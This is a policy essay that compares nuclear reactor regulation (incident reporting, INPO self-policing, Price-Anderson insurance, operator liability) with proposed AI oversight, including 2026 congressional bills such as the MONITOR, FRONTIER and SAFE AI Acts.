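In a 2025 paper, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell call for an external regulator with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise to follow an AI system through development, testing and use. Where feasible, they would use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things. This works best if engineers can state precisely what the system must never do. They can do that for a program that controls a valve, but it is much harder to write down everything that counts as helping someone make a weapon. Judge and colleagues accept that AI is opaque and controlled by technology companies, which creates problems that nuclear regulators have not faced.

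According to Hatz, Cha (2024) is among the scholars who would adapt IAEA functions such as setting standards and promoting safe use for AI. These functions don't depend on inspectors having a material to count.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of reactor regulation to copy for AI. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation at first but then closed off the leak. The reactor was at low power, so there was little harm. Engineers who studied the event warned that it could happen elsewhere, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open there, operators misread the situation for much longer, and about half the core melted.

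AI regulators could learn from near misses in the same way, without understanding exactly how a model works. Hatz cites Ortega's recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The breach of Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A nuclear regulator would find the exemption for testing odd, since the Chernobyl disaster also began during a test.

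After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers began using the term "safety culture" for the habits and attitudes that make staff put safety first. Researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to develop it too. An AI company could, for example, protect employees who report problems or let its safety staff stop a release. Outsiders can check whether such rules exist more easily than they can tell whether anyone uses them when a competitor is about to release a better model.

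### Can AI companies police one another?

Akhil Bhardwaj thinks companies should act before governments do. His *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another. If one is reckless, the others feel pressure to follow, and a serious accident at one could damage them all. He considers the nuclear industry's self-regulation a blueprint for AI companies.

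American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that another accident would shut down the whole industry. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site. It then gives the site a rating that other chief executives can see but the public cannot. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

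This worked well partly because most electricity companies at the time had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and employees. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff doubts they can police themselves, because of "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem across the industry.

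INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could shut plants down. For years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the following year, after further pressure from INPO, the company's top executives left. A similar body for AI might be useful for sharing reports of near misses, but it would probably need a regulator with the power to shut down operations.

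In September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If auditors can't stop a release, the arrangement will be closer to having INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, without the NRC, the federal regulator that can shut reactors down.

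### Insurance for nuclear accidents

Safety rules prevent some accidents, but somebody has to pay for those that still happen. In the 1950s private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability and guaranteed some compensation for the public.

Compensation comes in layers. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current sums:

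| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared second layer | Every reactor owner, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | Every reactor owner, up to a further 5% | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | Not specified |

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the most that owners can owe in a year at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion in total, so collecting the second layer would take more than six years. This limit protects the owners' finances but could leave victims waiting for compensation.

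No American accident has yet exhausted the primary insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, including living expenses for families who left the area. The owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times what the American system could provide.

The amount of liability cover required depends on the danger and the country. Under US federal rules (eCFR), some reactors between one and ten megawatts need only $2.5 million. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) lists $80 million for an operator in Argentina, and Armenia has not yet set an amount in law.

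Most countries with nuclear power also channel liability to the operator, making it responsible for an accident even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. Victims then have only one company to pursue. American law has much the same effect because the operator's coverage pays for anyone who is liable.

Cristian Trout proposed a version of this for AI in 2024. Frontier developers alone would be liable for catastrophes their models cause, and victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Without insurance, the threat of a $100 billion claim means little to a company worth $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done.

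A lack of accident statistics need not stop insurers from pricing AI risk. In 1957, insurers had almost none for reactors, but they pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised another $500 million. Insurance therefore needs less evidence about risk than licensing does, provided insurers' cover is capped and the state pays for part of the losses above the cap.

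The case for a liability cap is weaker. Congress limited nuclear liability because private companies would not build reactors otherwise. AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap, so granting one would be a giveaway unless they accepted strict liability and compulsory insurance in return. Congress would also have to decide how much of the risk the public should bear. Compensation would be impossible after the worst outcomes AI companies warn about, because nobody would survive to receive it.

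The shared second layer may be more useful. Every reactor owner can lose money when another has an accident, so they all have a financial reason to support INPO. If five AI companies had to fund a $15 billion pool, each would owe $3 billion after a disaster at any of them. That would give them a strong reason to check one another's safety work, although they might also use those checks to hold back a competitor.

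### Who would be the operator?

A nuclear accident happens at a site with a licensed operator, and the NRC has to approve any transfer of the plant. AI has a clear operator when a developer keeps its model on its own servers. The developer can change the model, switch it off and see how people use it. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, it isn't hard to say who should pay.

Suppose instead that a start-up downloads an open-weight model, trains away its safeguards and sells access to the result through a cloud company. A customer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. There are now four candidates:

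| Possible operator | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Could have tested the model before publishing it | Cannot control or recall the copies, and may be abroad |
| Start-up | Removed the safeguards | May have no money or insurance |
| Cloud company | Can pay, and can cut off access | May not know what its customers are running |
| Customer | Carried out the attack | May be anonymous |

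A law could make the developer responsible for a model until someone modifies it substantially, and then transfer responsibility to whoever modified it. But "substantially" is hard to define. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes responsible for a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that much.

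Another option is to make the developer liable for any use of its published weights that it could reasonably have expected. This would discourage companies from publishing dangerous models, but also many harmless ones, because few developers can predict every use. It would have little effect on a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

Trout's proposal therefore fits models that developers host themselves well, and these have included most frontier models so far. For modified open-weight models, courts would probably have to divide the blame, and victims would lose the main benefit of the nuclear system, which is knowing in advance whom to claim from.

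### The bills in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that licensing, which OpenAI had called for in 2023, soon fell out of favour in Washington. The idea returned in late 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What else it would do | Closest nuclear equivalent |
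|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before release | The operating licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards | INPO, with a regulator behind it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and make developers liable for some harms | The NRC's inspectors, who work permanently at each plant |

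The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would give the administration's informal system of early access a legal basis. It is the closest of the three bills to reactor licensing in form, but its regulator would have to approve models without the decades of failure data that the NRC has for reactors.

The FRONTIER Act would require less. As introduced in July, it would make companies publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the government would license the reviewers and could suspend development if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

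Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of competing private verifiers and so could be expected to favor the bill, praises it for setting a single standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", without fixing a method of testing. The standard's broad wording doesn't necessarily make it unenforceable, since the Atomic Energy Act also requires only "adequate protection" of the public, and regulators licensed reactors for decades before the NRC adopted numerical goals. Fathom raises a more serious concern, that the government should be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Reactor regulators do most of their work before that point.

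The SAFE AI Act borrows the most from nuclear practice. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, much as the NRC reviews a reactor before it starts up. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which has no real equivalent in reactor licensing. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule suits cases like the Hugging Face breach better than cases in which a customer deliberately misuses a modified model. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the act would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules.

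The choice between private and government testers matters because whoever pays a tester can influence the result. Private testers who compete for AI companies' business may be tempted to go easy on them, although the government could revoke their licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. According to Hatz's review, Stein and colleagues would have private auditors check governance and security and a public body run the tests most critical to safety.

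The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for approval before release will bind only to the extent that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could deploy the model if the agency didn't finish in time. A reactor, by contrast, can't operate until the NRC approves it. The AI rule would therefore favour the developer when an understaffed agency misses its deadline, which is the opposite of affirmative safety.

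Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP expects them to struggle because Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed at once, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but until the standards and evaluators were in place, officials deciding whether an order was needed would have to rely largely on what companies chose to tell them.
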